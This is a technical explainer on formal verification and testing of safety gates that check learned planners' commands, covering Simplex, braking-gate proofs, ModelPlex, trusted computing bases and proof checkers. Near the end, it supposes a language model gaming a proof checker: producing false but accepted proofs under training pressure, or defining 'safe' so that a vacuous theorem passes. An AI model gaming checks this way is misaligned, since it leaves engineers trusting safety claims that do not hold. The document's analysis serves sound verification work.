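# Formal verification and testing of safety gates for learned planners

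## What is a safety gate, and why place one after a learned planner?

A safety gate is a small program that checks each plan from a larger program, the planner, before a machine carries it out. The planner takes in the state of the world and proposes a plan, such as an acceleration for a car or a path for a robot arm. Engineers once wrote all planners by hand, but many are now learned. In a learned planner, a training procedure sets the numbers inside a neural network from examples or from trial and error, and no engineer writes down the steps that lead from an input to a plan. The gate is ordinary code that compares each plan with a fixed formal condition, called the rule, and admits or rejects it.

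A car at speed needs a command at every moment, so rejecting the planner's output is not enough to keep it safe. The arrangement therefore includes a fallback, which is a simple action such as braking to a stop that engineers have separately shown to be safe. The fourth part is the machine that carries out the command.

### One decision cycle

For example, a vehicle might be driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its software repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors supply the speed and the distance to the obstacle, and the planner proposes an acceleration. The gate calculates where the vehicle would be at the start of the next cycle, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the proposal. If the vehicle could still stop before the obstacle from there, the gate passes the acceleration on to the motor. Otherwise, the gate discards the proposal and the fallback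 applies the brakes.

The gate therefore admits an acceleration only if the vehicle could still stop afterwards. Only requiring the vehicle not to touch the obstacle during the cycle would not be enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time. The paper distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state in which the bad event has not happened, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep preventing it forever. The braking gate keeps the vehicle in the safe set, so the brakes will still suffice at the next cycle, whatever the planner proposes then. A proof about one cycle can therefore cover a whole journey.

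Some gates do not read the plan. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision module that monitors the machine's state and switches to the fallback if the machine could leave its region of safe operation within the next update period. If the module has no information about what the planner will command, it has to allow for the worst command available. A gate that reads the plan can be more permissive, meaning that it rejects fewer safe plans. Near an obstacle, for example, it can allow gentle acceleration even when full throttle would cause a collision.

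### From factory upgrades to learned planners

The arrangement goes back to the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s for industrial control software rather than machine learning. Industrial operators were afraid to modify their own control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had shown on a pilot plant that a minor change to the process would raise yield and quality. The line manager opposed the change because the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

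The standard defence against computer failure is to run several copies of the software and take a majority vote, but this does not help with upgrades, a difficulty Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels any improvement, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex drops the requirement that the versions agree. A new and complex controller can issue any command as long as the plant stays within stated limits, and a trusted controller takes over if the plant leaves them. In modules that need one, a "safety unit" also handles all communication between the new controller and the rest of the system, so it can keep that controller in a safe state.

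To demonstrate the idea, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked at the application level. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve control but not worsen it. This test covers only the bugs that spectators thought of. The same report also gives a theorem that a version with three computers tolerates an unlimited number of application-level errors in the complex controller, including ones nobody has thought of. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the software can observe and control the state of the plant.

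Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated Simplex on a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, adopted it because formally verifying all the control software in a machine is often impractical. By then, Simplex was no longer only a method for upgrades. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, described it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

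A learned planner can replace the untrusted controller without any change to the scheme. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots whose software includes foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. Aerospace engineers call much the same design runtime assurance, control theorists call it a safety filter, and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) call it a shield.

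| Part | Phan and colleagues | Hobbs and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | advanced controller | primary controller | learning-enabled controller |
| Gate | decision module | monitor | runtime monitor with switching or shielding |
| Fallback | baseline controller | backup controller | verified safe controller |
| Machine | plant | system under control | cyber-physical system |

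The word "filter" sometimes refers to a mechanism that can modify a command as well as accept or reject it. Hobbs and colleagues define the assurance mechanism as a function that takes the machine's state and the desired command and returns an actual command, which must be safe and should otherwise be as close as possible to the desired one. Such a filter can reduce an excessive acceleration to the largest safe value, whereas a plain gate would reject the command and brake. In the safety argument, the filter counts as a gate combined with a fallback that is gentler than full braking.

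### Proof and testing

Engineers have two main ways to support the claim that a gate works. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input that a model allows. Testing means running the program on a sample of inputs and observing its behaviour.

A one-line program shows the difference. It limits a motor command *u* to the range from −1 to 1 by computing max(−1, min(1, *u*)).

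Verification uses a single argument that covers every real number *u*. Because min(1, *u*) is never above 1, the larger of this value and −1 is always between −1 and 1, inclusive.

To test the program, one feeds it ten thousand commands, some of them extreme, and checks that each output lies in the range. The result holds for those commands, but a conclusion about any others needs a further argument, perhaps a statistical one.

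The proof covers only the cases that its model allows. The model treats *u* as a real number, but a processor can also hold a value called "not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. Depending on the programming language, the program may pass that value through to the motor. The proof is still correct but doesn't cover this case, whereas a tester who happened to try the value would see the fault.

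Definitions of verification also vary. Hobbs and colleagues define it as any activity that determines whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"), which can include testing. Validation determines whether the system meets its user's needs ("Did we build the right system?"). A gate can pass verification but fail validation if engineers have proved that it enforces a rule, but the rule is wrong.

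Safety gates are often described as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Determinism lets an engineer replay a logged decision and get the same result, and it makes proofs easier to write because chance plays no part. But a deterministic gate can still be wrong. If a programmer reverses the comparison in the braking gate, it will consistently admit an acceleration exactly when the vehicle could not stop. Determinism also does not distinguish gates from learned planners, since a neural network with fixed weights and no random sampling can be deterministic too.

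A gate is frozen if its code, rule and parameters stay unchanged while the planner may change. The definition includes parameters because changing them can alter the gate even if the code stays the same. For example, an engineer might reduce needless stops by raising the braking gate's figure for how hard the brakes can slow the vehicle. Freezing the gate preserves the evidence engineers have gathered about it, along with any faults they missed.

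A planner is opaque if an assessor cannot predict what it will propose by examining its internals. The assessor may have a complete copy of the network and be able to run it on any chosen input, but still be unable to use the network's numbers to reach reliable conclusions about inputs that nobody has run. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, a survey of 641 papers on driving, conclude that this opacity makes formal safety verification and debugging extremely hard. Zheng and colleagues agree about large models and add that the usual measures used to test a network, such as its accuracy or the diversity of its test inputs, give limited evidence about the safety of the whole vehicle. Their paper is a research agenda that grew out of a seminar, so its claims are informed opinion rather than experimental results.

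### Why engineers want the argument to rest on the gate

Certification, the process of determining whether a system conforms to the standards for its class, is slow and expensive. Learned planners change often because developers retrain them whenever new data exposes a weakness. If every new version needed a safety argument written from scratch, the argument would lag behind the software unless developers stopped improving the planner. The factory managers in Sha's account faced the same choice and kept their old software.

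A gate appears to make safety easier to prove. It only has to check whether a vehicle could still stop, which is far easier than deciding how to drive it through a city, so the gate can be a program small enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the safety proof does not become harder as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the planner.

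The planner can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's design did not require anyone to verify the pilot.

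The same authors present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety and warn against treating it as a substitute for having some confidence in the planner. One reason is that the gate's guarantee covers only the property in its rule. In the braking example, that property is avoiding a collision with an obstacle ahead, so a planner could satisfy the rule while blocking an ambulance or stopping on a level crossing.

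### A production car with a conventional safety layer

Hu and colleagues observe that on real roads, developers often confine learned methods to higher-level decisions and put more predictable conventional software underneath. NVIDIA gives its learned model a larger role in the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, does the core driving alongside a "parallel classical safety stack". In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, the company's head of automotive, says that the pairing provides redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that it expected the system on US roads by the end of the year at Level 2, which means that a human driver supervises throughout.

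The classical stack is part of a wider safety system called Halos. NVIDIA (2025) published a diagram of Halos that is close to the four-part scheme, with labels that include an end-to-end foundation model, safety guardrails, a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan", and control. In a June 2026 account, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions, analyzed and designed to behave within defined bounds", and lists automatic emergency braking among the functions of this layer. NVIDIA does not claim there to have proved that the guardrails stay within those bounds, and the account contains no rule that an outsider could check.

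The trigger for the fallback is also uncertain. According to TechInformed's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), Huang, the company's chief executive, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low. A test of confidence differs from a test of stopping distance, since a network can be confident and wrong. Huang also said that the car would keep receiving newer versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's learned driving model, which makes a frozen gate attractive. But NVIDIA offers over-the-air updates throughout the life of a car, and an update could replace the safety stack as well as the planner, so the maker decides at every release whether the gate stays frozen.

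Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also places a check after its learned planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories from its generative driving model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is itself "AI-based" and checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws with the help of reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. To the extent that the checker is learned, it is also opaque to an assessor, who can no longer rely on a short proof about a small program. Waymo therefore offers empirical evidence from its road mileage and a much larger volume of simulated driving.

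## What does a proof about a gate establish?

The safety proof for the braking gate takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the vehicle is moving at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*. The planner proposes an acceleration *a*, which the vehicle will hold for one control period *T*, the time between two decisions. Engineers guarantee that the brakes can slow the vehicle at a rate of at least *b*.

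A vehicle moving at speed *v* that brakes at rate *b* takes *v*/*b* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*).

The gate adds up the distance the vehicle would need if it carried out the proposal. During the period, it would cover vT + aT²/2 and reach the speed v + aT. From that speed, it would need a further (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The gate admits the proposal if the total fits into the distance available:

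vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

The gate also requires the final speed, v + aT, to be at least zero. Otherwise, a proposal could make the vehicle stop and reverse within one period, and the formula would miss the moment when it was closest to the obstacle.

For example, if v = 20 m/s, a = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and b = 6 m/s², the vehicle would cover 2.01 metres during the period, reach 20.2 m/s and need another 34.0 metres to stop. The gate therefore admits the proposal only if the obstacle is at least about 36.0 metres away.

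### Why the vehicle can always stop

The proof shows that v²/(2b) ≤ *d* throughout the journey, meaning that the stopping distance never exceeds *d*, the distance to the obstacle. The stopping distance cannot be negative, so *d* cannot become negative either, and the vehicle never drives into the obstacle.

The condition has to hold when the gate takes over. A parked vehicle meets it, because its stopping distance is zero.

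Suppose the condition holds and the gate admits a proposal. One period later, the speed is v′ = v + aT and the distance is d′ = d − vT − aT²/2. Subtracting vT + aT²/2 from both sides of the gate's inequality gives v′²/(2b) ≤ d′, which is the same condition for the new speed and distance. The vehicle cannot hit the obstacle partway through the period, because it only moves forwards and so is closest at the end.

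Now suppose the gate rejects the proposal and the fallback brakes at rate *b*. If the vehicle is still moving after one period, its speed is v − bT and it has covered vT − bT²/2. Its stopping distance is now

(v − bT)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) − (vT − bT²/2)

The stopping distance and the distance to the obstacle have both shrunk by the distance the vehicle covered, so the condition still holds. If the vehicle stops before the period ends, it has travelled only its original stopping distance, which was at most *d*. Brakes stronger than *b* shorten the stopping distance.

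Every cycle consists of either an admitted plan or a period of braking, so the condition survives any number of cycles.

In the table, a vehicle starts 36.02 metres from the obstacle. Its planner proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² twice. The gate admits the first proposal and rejects the second, so the fallback brakes.

| Time | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Stopping distance | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
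| 0 s | 20.0 m/s | 36.02 m | 33.33 m | 2.69 m |
| 0.1 s, after accelerating | 20.2 m/s | 34.01 m | 34.00 m | 0.007 m |
| 0.2 s, after braking | 19.6 m/s | 32.02 m | 32.01 m | 0.007 m |

If the fallback keeps braking at exactly *b*, the vehicle stops seven millimetres from the obstacle, which the proof allows. Engineers who want a larger gap have to write it into the rule, for example by measuring *d* to a point one metre in front of the obstacle.

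### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and after every cycle. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) lists the three facts that a proof by invariant needs: the starting conditions imply the invariant, each cycle preserves it, and the invariant implies the safety property.

The safety property itself often cannot serve as the invariant. The speeding car two feet from a wall satisfies d ≥ 0 now, but not a moment later. The person writing the proof may have to strengthen the safety property until each cycle preserves it (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). In the braking example, the stronger condition is that the vehicle can still stop.

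Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* gives almost the same example for KeYmaera X, a theorem prover (a program that checks each step of a formal proof). Their car drives in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle and chooses between full acceleration and full braking. A disturbance in the model may make the car speed up more, or slow down less, than its controller commands. With the disturbance set to zero, their test for accelerating is the same as the braking gate's rule, except that it requires a little distance to spare.

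A disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² would raise the required distance in the example from 36.0 to 39.3 metres. The rule has to allow for the worst disturbance in the range, however rare it is. Fulton and Platzer argue against ignoring disturbances with a probability of only 5%, because one might still happen during a long drive.

The braking proof makes no assumptions about the planner. It uses the number *a*, but the invariant holds whether *a* comes from a neural network, a coin toss or a planner that keeps resubmitting variations of a rejected plan.

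### A safety theorem for other machines

The braking proof covers one vehicle on a straight line. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result. In this design, a backup controller takes the planner's next command and adds commands that should keep the machine safe afterwards. The gate checks the whole sequence and stores it if it passes. For the braking vehicle, the sequence would be to accelerate at *a* for one period, then brake to a stop and hold the brakes.

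The theorem depends on the definition of a permanently safe sequence. A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the machine stays within its limits while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur. Mehmood and colleagues call a gate a decision module, and call it correct if it accepts only sequences that are permanently safe from the current state.

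Their safety theorem has two premises: the machine starts with a permanently safe sequence stored, and the decision module is correct. Under these premises, the machine always stays within its limits, regardless of what the planner and the backup controller produce.

The proof uses the invariant that the stored sequence is permanently safe. This is true at the start by assumption. In each cycle, the gate either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with another permanently safe one. The machine then carries out the first command, and by definition the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state. Every command that reaches the machine comes from such a sequence, so the machine never leaves its limits.

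Unlike the braking proof, this one allows the backup controller to be faulty. If the backup controller fails to find a safe sequence, or if the gate's check takes too long, the machine continues with the sequence it stored earlier. Mehmood and colleagues tested this on groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly. With the gate, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

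In exchange, the gate has to predict the result of a whole command sequence while the machine is running, which requires an accurate model of the machine.

### Why soundness is not enough

Mehmood and colleagues point out that a correct decision module could reject every sequence. The definition of correctness only restricts which sequences the gate may accept, so a gate that accepts none satisfies it. Such a gate is sound, meaning it never admits an unsafe plan, but it is useless because it also rejects every safe one.

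Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a separate transparency theorem, which gives conditions under which the planner keeps control throughout. It makes three demands:

- **Planner:** In every state the machine encounters, the planner's command must be recoverable, which means that a permanently safe sequence exists from the state it leads to.
- **Backup controller:** Whenever a permanently safe sequence starts with the planner's command, the backup controller must find one.
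- **Gate:** The gate must be optimal, which means that it accepts every permanently safe sequence and no others.

In the proof, the planner proposes a recoverable command, so a permanently safe sequence starts with it. The backup controller finds such a sequence, the gate accepts it, and the machine carries out its first command, which is the planner's own.

The braking gate is close to optimal in its own model. If *b* is the hardest braking available and the vehicle cannot steer, any forward-moving plan that the gate rejects would make a collision unavoidable. A real car could sometimes steer around the obstacle, so on the road the gate would reject some safe plans.

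Unlike the safety theorem, the transparency theorem requires that all the planner's commands be recoverable. Engineers usually cannot show this in advance if the planner is opaque. They can still prove that the car will not hit the obstacle, but they have to run the planner to find out how often the fallback will interrupt it.

### How NASA's framework treats the planner as a black box

*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, gives a general proof that leaves the planner unspecified. It describes the planner, gate, fallback and machine together as a hybrid program. Such a program combines computing steps with differential equations, so it can describe both a controller's decisions and the motion that follows.

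The program repeats a simple choice. If a switching condition *M* holds, the planner controls the machine, and the gate checks *M* again within τ seconds. If *M* fails, the fallback takes over. The team used the theorem prover PVS to prove a rule that reduces the safety of the whole arrangement to three smaller proofs. These use a handover condition *G*, which describes states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe:

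1. The machine starts in a safe state, and either *M* or *G* holds.
2. If the planner takes control in a safe state, the machine remains safe under the gate's regular checks, and *G* holds whenever *M* does not.
3. If the fallback takes over in a state where *G* holds, the machine stays safe for as long as the fallback runs.

The team applied the rule to a vehicle that must stay a fixed distance from a wall. The planner can be any function that returns a positive acceleration no greater than a bound *A*. A single proof therefore covers every such planner, including networks not yet trained.

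Slagel and colleagues also report that the proof process was crucial in finding the longest safe interval between the gate's checks. A vehicle can pass the switching threshold immediately after a check and continue undetected until the next one, so the threshold has to leave room for that extra movement.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues apply the method to three drone examples. In one, a drone must stay inside a circular airspace. The planner flies it in an inner circle, and the fallback turns it back towards the centre if it enters the surrounding ring. The proof requires the ring to be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between two checks plus twice the radius of its widest turn. A drone with a top speed of 20 m/s, half a second between checks and a turning radius of up to 50 metres would need a ring at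 least 110 metres wide.

These proofs still assume a limit on the acceleration or speed the planner can produce. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, has the same requirement. Its safety theorem needs no proof about the planner's code, but engineers must know the set of all commands the planner could issue. The gate checks two periods ahead, allowing for the worst of these commands, so that the fallback can act at least once before the machine leaves the safe region.

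The braking example shows how much extra distance this caution requires. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate at up to 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, a gate that followed the rule of Desai and colleagues would leave the planner in control only if the obstacle was at least 40.1 metres away. The braking gate, which checks the plan, would let the vehicle coast with the obstacle 35.3 metres away.

### Three claims behind "the gate is safe"

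All these proofs are about mathematical models. To conclude that a real vehicle is safe, engineers need to support three claims: the rule is safe in the model, the code implements the rule, and the machine behaves as it does in the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of formal safety rules for self-driving cars, gives a proof about its model but leaves open whether the model represents real driving and whether an implementation is faithful to the model's conditions.

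The algebra for the braking gate shows only that the rule is safe in the model. It would still be valid if a programmer had left the term vT out of the code or a wet road had halved the braking rate.

Platzer illustrates the gap with a file containing a verified model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and running the proof again would not make any car safer. The model is not even accurate for balls, because it assumes they lose no speed when they bounce.

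The claim about code can be proved, since a program is also a formal object. Platzer describes VeriPhy, a tool that uses a chain of theorem provers to turn a verified model into machine code. The claim about the machine relates a formula to a physical object. No proof can show that a particular set of brakes achieves 6 m/s², so engineers have to measure the deceleration.

### How ModelPlex derives a check from a proof

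ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, uses measurements to connect a proof about a model with a running machine. It checks whether the model allows the change between the machine's states at two successive moments. The proof shows that the model reaches only safe states from a suitable start, so if every measured change fits the model, the real machine has stayed in safe states too.

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank that must not overflow. The tank has a maximum level *m* and a current level *x*. A controller chooses the flow *f* at least once every ε seconds, and a negative flow drains the tank. In the model, the controller may choose any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

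ModelPlex starts with the statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier measurements to the later ones. KeYmaera X then breaks the model into simpler parts. It replaces the repeating loop with a single cycle, turns the limit on the flow into an inequality and solves the differential equation for the water level. The prover removes everything it can settle in advance. The remaining conditions depend on measurements, and the machine checks them as it runs:

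- The flow satisfies −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
- The new level equals x + ft, where *t* is the time since the last decision.
- The time *t* is between 0 and ε, and neither level is negative.

For example, suppose the maximum level is 10, the current level is 9.8 and the controller runs at least every half second. The flow must then be at most 0.4. If the controller proposes 0.6, the check fails before the valve opens. If the controller chooses zero flow but the level still rises to 9.9, the new level does not match the prediction, perhaps because a valve has stuck.

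Deriving these conditions by hand is error-prone. The program for the tank resets its clock to zero before the water flows, and Mitsch and Platzer warn that someone reading the program might wrongly require the clock to be zero at the end of the cycle. Deriving the conditions inside the prover avoids such mistakes.

A controller monitor is the part of the check that examines a command before the machine carries it out, so it serves as a gate. In Fulton and Platzer's controller monitor for their car, the condition for accelerating contains the braking rule with allowances for disturbance. A rule for a gate can therefore come directly from the safety proof.

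A model monitor checks what happened after a command, so by the time it detects that the machine has departed from the model, the machine may already be unsafe. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before the command takes effect whether any departure up to a chosen size could break the invariant before the next cycle. If one could, the fallback takes over. This guarantee requires the real departure to stay within the chosen size, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the machine can differ from the model without limit.

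Fulton and Platzer use the controller monitor and the model monitor while a planner learns by trial and error. As long as the model monitor passes, the planner may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. They prove that any policy learned this way is safe if the equations of motion are accurate. When the model monitor fails, their algorithm lifts the restriction, because the proof no longer identifies which actions are safe. It then rewards the planner for returning to states where the model's predictions match the measurements. In their experiments, this quickly brought the planner back to the region that the proof covers, but they do not guarantee safety while it is outside that region.

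## What does the proof assume about code, tools and hardware?

Even a proof that the gate's code implements the braking rule relies on a compiler to translate the program and an operating system to run it, among other things. The trusted base is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the running system. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security, which reduced the security of a whole system to that of a few components.

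The table lists the layers for the braking gate, with an example of what could go wrong in each.

| Layer | What must be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The theorem about the code describes the gate's real duty | The theorem covers speeds up to 30 m/s, but the vehicle reaches 35 m/s |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof about code that omits the term vT |
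| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the source code | The machine code swaps the two sides of the comparison |
| Libraries | Each function does what the proof takes it to do | A function returns a distance from an incomplete sensor message |
| Operating system | It runs the gate and protects its memory | Another program overwrites the braking rate *b* |
| Processor and memory | They work as documented | Radiation flips a bit in the stored distance |
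| Timing | The gate answers once every period *T* | The vehicle keeps accelerating while the gate is late |

### Rounding and overflow

A processor stores most numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. This rounding can make the braking gate admit a plan that it would reject if the arithmetic were exact.

Suppose a processor keeps four significant digits. As before, the vehicle travels at 20 m/s, the planner proposes 2 m/s², the period is 0.1 s and the brakes achieve 6 m/s². The obstacle is 36.01 metres away. The exact total is 2.01 + 20.2²/12, or about 36.013 metres, so the rule rejects the proposal. But the processor calculates 20.2² = 408.04 and stores 408.0. Dividing by 12 gives 34.00, and adding 2.010 gives 36.01. This is no greater than the distance to the obstacle, so the gate admits the proposal, although the vehicle would need about three millimetres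 more to stop in time.

Real processors keep more digits. In the common single-precision format, neighbouring values near 36 metres are about four millionths of a metre apart. An error that small is physically negligible, but the theorem assumes exact numbers, so it is still false for the program.

A proof can account for rounding by bounding the error. In single precision, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most *u* = 2⁻²⁴ in size, as long as no result is too large or too small for the format. If the proposed acceleration is positive, the gate only adds, multiplies and divides positive numbers, and each term in the total picks up at most seven of these factors. Calculating v + aT contributes two. Squaring the result doubles these to four and adds one for its own rounding. The division and the final addition add one each.

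The computed total is therefore at least (1 − u)⁷ times the exact total. For distances up to 200 metres, any shortfall is less than a tenth of a millimetre. If the gate requires a margin of one millimetre, every such plan it admits also satisfies the exact rule for the stored inputs. Proposals to slow down need a separate bound because they involve a subtraction.

The margin does not cover rounding that occurs before the gate receives its inputs. Near four million metres, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 25 centimetres apart. If software calculates *d* by subtracting two map positions of that size, the result could be wrong by up to 25 centimetres.

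The bound also depends on how the processor rounds. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program. CompCert's proof assumes that the processor rounds to the nearest number and that nothing changes this setting. A gate would violate the assumption if it switched the processor to rounding upwards instead of adding a margin, or if it called a library function that changed the setting and did not restore it.

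C compilers may also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which can slightly change the result. The one-millimetre margin covers this change because the combined instruction rounds once instead of twice.

Whole numbers of millimetres make rounding easier to track, but they can overflow. A speed of 50 m/s is 50,000 mm/s, and its square is 2.5 billion, which exceeds the largest signed 32-bit integer (about 2.1 billion). On many processors the result wraps round to a negative number, so the gate would calculate a negative stopping distance and admit almost anything. The same code would work at 46 m/s, so a test at ordinary road speeds would not reveal the fault.

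### Errors in the formal statement

Checking tools can find overflow automatically, but a person must specify most of what a program should do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published such specifications for the C library aws-c-common as 169 "unit proofs". Each proof calls one library function, states assumptions about the inputs and asserts what should be true afterwards. The tool CBMC then searches for any input, up to a size limit, that satisfies the assumptions but violates an assertion.

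*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports a year's work adapting these proofs to other tools. The team moved all 169 to SeaHorn, a tool similar to CBMC, and 153 to KLEE, which explores a program's paths with symbolic inputs. The paper's appendix describes seven faults, six of them in the specifications and supporting code.

One fault concerned a data structure that holds a block of memory. Its validity condition tested the length of the stored data instead of the capacity of the block, so it accepted a structure that recorded a capacity but had no memory allocated. The error had been there for at least two years. The researchers had at first modelled memory allocation as always succeeding, and SeaHorn reported that the program could never reach some of the assertions. When they allowed allocation to fail, a proof failed, which led them to the error. AWS then reviewed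 all its CBMC proofs and fixed many other problems.

Another proof concerned a multiplication that should report overflow, but its assertion checked whether adding the inputs would overflow. To save computing time, the proof limited one input to zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong assertion happened to hold for both. SeaHorn was fast enough to check every value and found a counterexample. AWS corrected the assertion, but the CBMC version of the library replaced the multiplication with CBMC's own operation, so the corrected proof still did not check the code that customers run.

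A similar substitution hid the seventh fault, which was in the library itself. CBMC analyzed a substitute for a function that tests whether memory contains only zeros. SeaHorn analyzed the real function and found that it could give the wrong answer because it broke a C rule about accessing memory. The paper's main text nevertheless reports no new bugs in the library, and Priya and colleagues do not know whether this one affects production software.

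A proof about the braking gate could go wrong in the same ways. If an engineer mistakenly assumed that the speed was both above and below zero, there would be no cases left to check, so every assertion would pass. SeaHorn can catch this kind of mistake by searching for unreachable assertions.

A more general check is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this to IronFleet, a verified program that keeps copies of a service on several computers. They changed seven lines to disable the code that stops the service from carrying out the same request twice, and IronFleet still passed verification. Its developers replied that they knew of the gap and had not set out to prove this property. For the braking gate, an engineer could delete the term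 vT from the code and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the formal statement is too weak.

### Proof checkers and machine-written proofs

Proof assistants such as Coq, which CompCert's developers used, separate finding a proof from checking it. A search procedure may construct the proof by any method, including calling outside programs. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step. Ringer and colleagues mention a checker of fewer than 2,700 lines for proofs about machine code.

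The kernel checks every proof the same way, no matter who wrote it. If a language model invents a lemma or skips a case, the kernel rejects the result. Engineers therefore don't need to trust the model or read the proof to know that the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms.

Proof-checking kernels have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a rate of about one critical bug a year in Coq. One bug affected data types with more than 255 constructors and let a user prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. They consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers relied on such a bug by accident, because the false proof would have had to raise no suspicion among reviewers and permit a compiler error so rare that tests missed it.

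This reassurance is weaker for machine-written proofs. It relies partly on the developers not trying to get false proofs past the kernel, whereas training a system to produce accepted proofs rewards any proof the kernel accepts, including a false one. A second, independently written checker reduces the risk, because the same false proof would have to pass both.

Coq can accept a false result even without a bug. It has an option to turn off the check that functions terminate, and Monniaux and Boulmé show that a few lines of code can then prove a contradiction. An author can also add a false axiom, such as the existence of a natural number below zero. Coq's separate checker can list the places where someone has disabled the termination check, and there are none in CompCert. Anyone who receives a machine-written proof should look for disabled termination checks and false axioms.

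A person also has to read the theorem. Ringer and colleagues describe Pollack's distinction between the formal question of whether a proof is valid and the informal question of whether its conclusion means what people think it means. A kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. Suppose a language model writes both the theorem and the proof for the braking gate, and defines "safe" so that every state qualifies. The kernel would accept the proof even if the gate admitted every plan. Reviewers can leave the proof steps to the kernel, but they have to examine the definitions as carefully as if a person had written them.

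### What went wrong in a verified compiler

CompCert's theorem applies if compilation succeeds and the source program contains no undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for operations such as reading past the end of an array. According to Ringer and colleagues, tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

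Monniaux and Boulmé looked for the remaining weak points in CompCert and two extended versions of it. All the bugs they describe were outside the verified parts, and two were in the unverified stage that interprets the source text. One of these two made CompCert confuse two variables with the same name and give an array three bytes instead of four.

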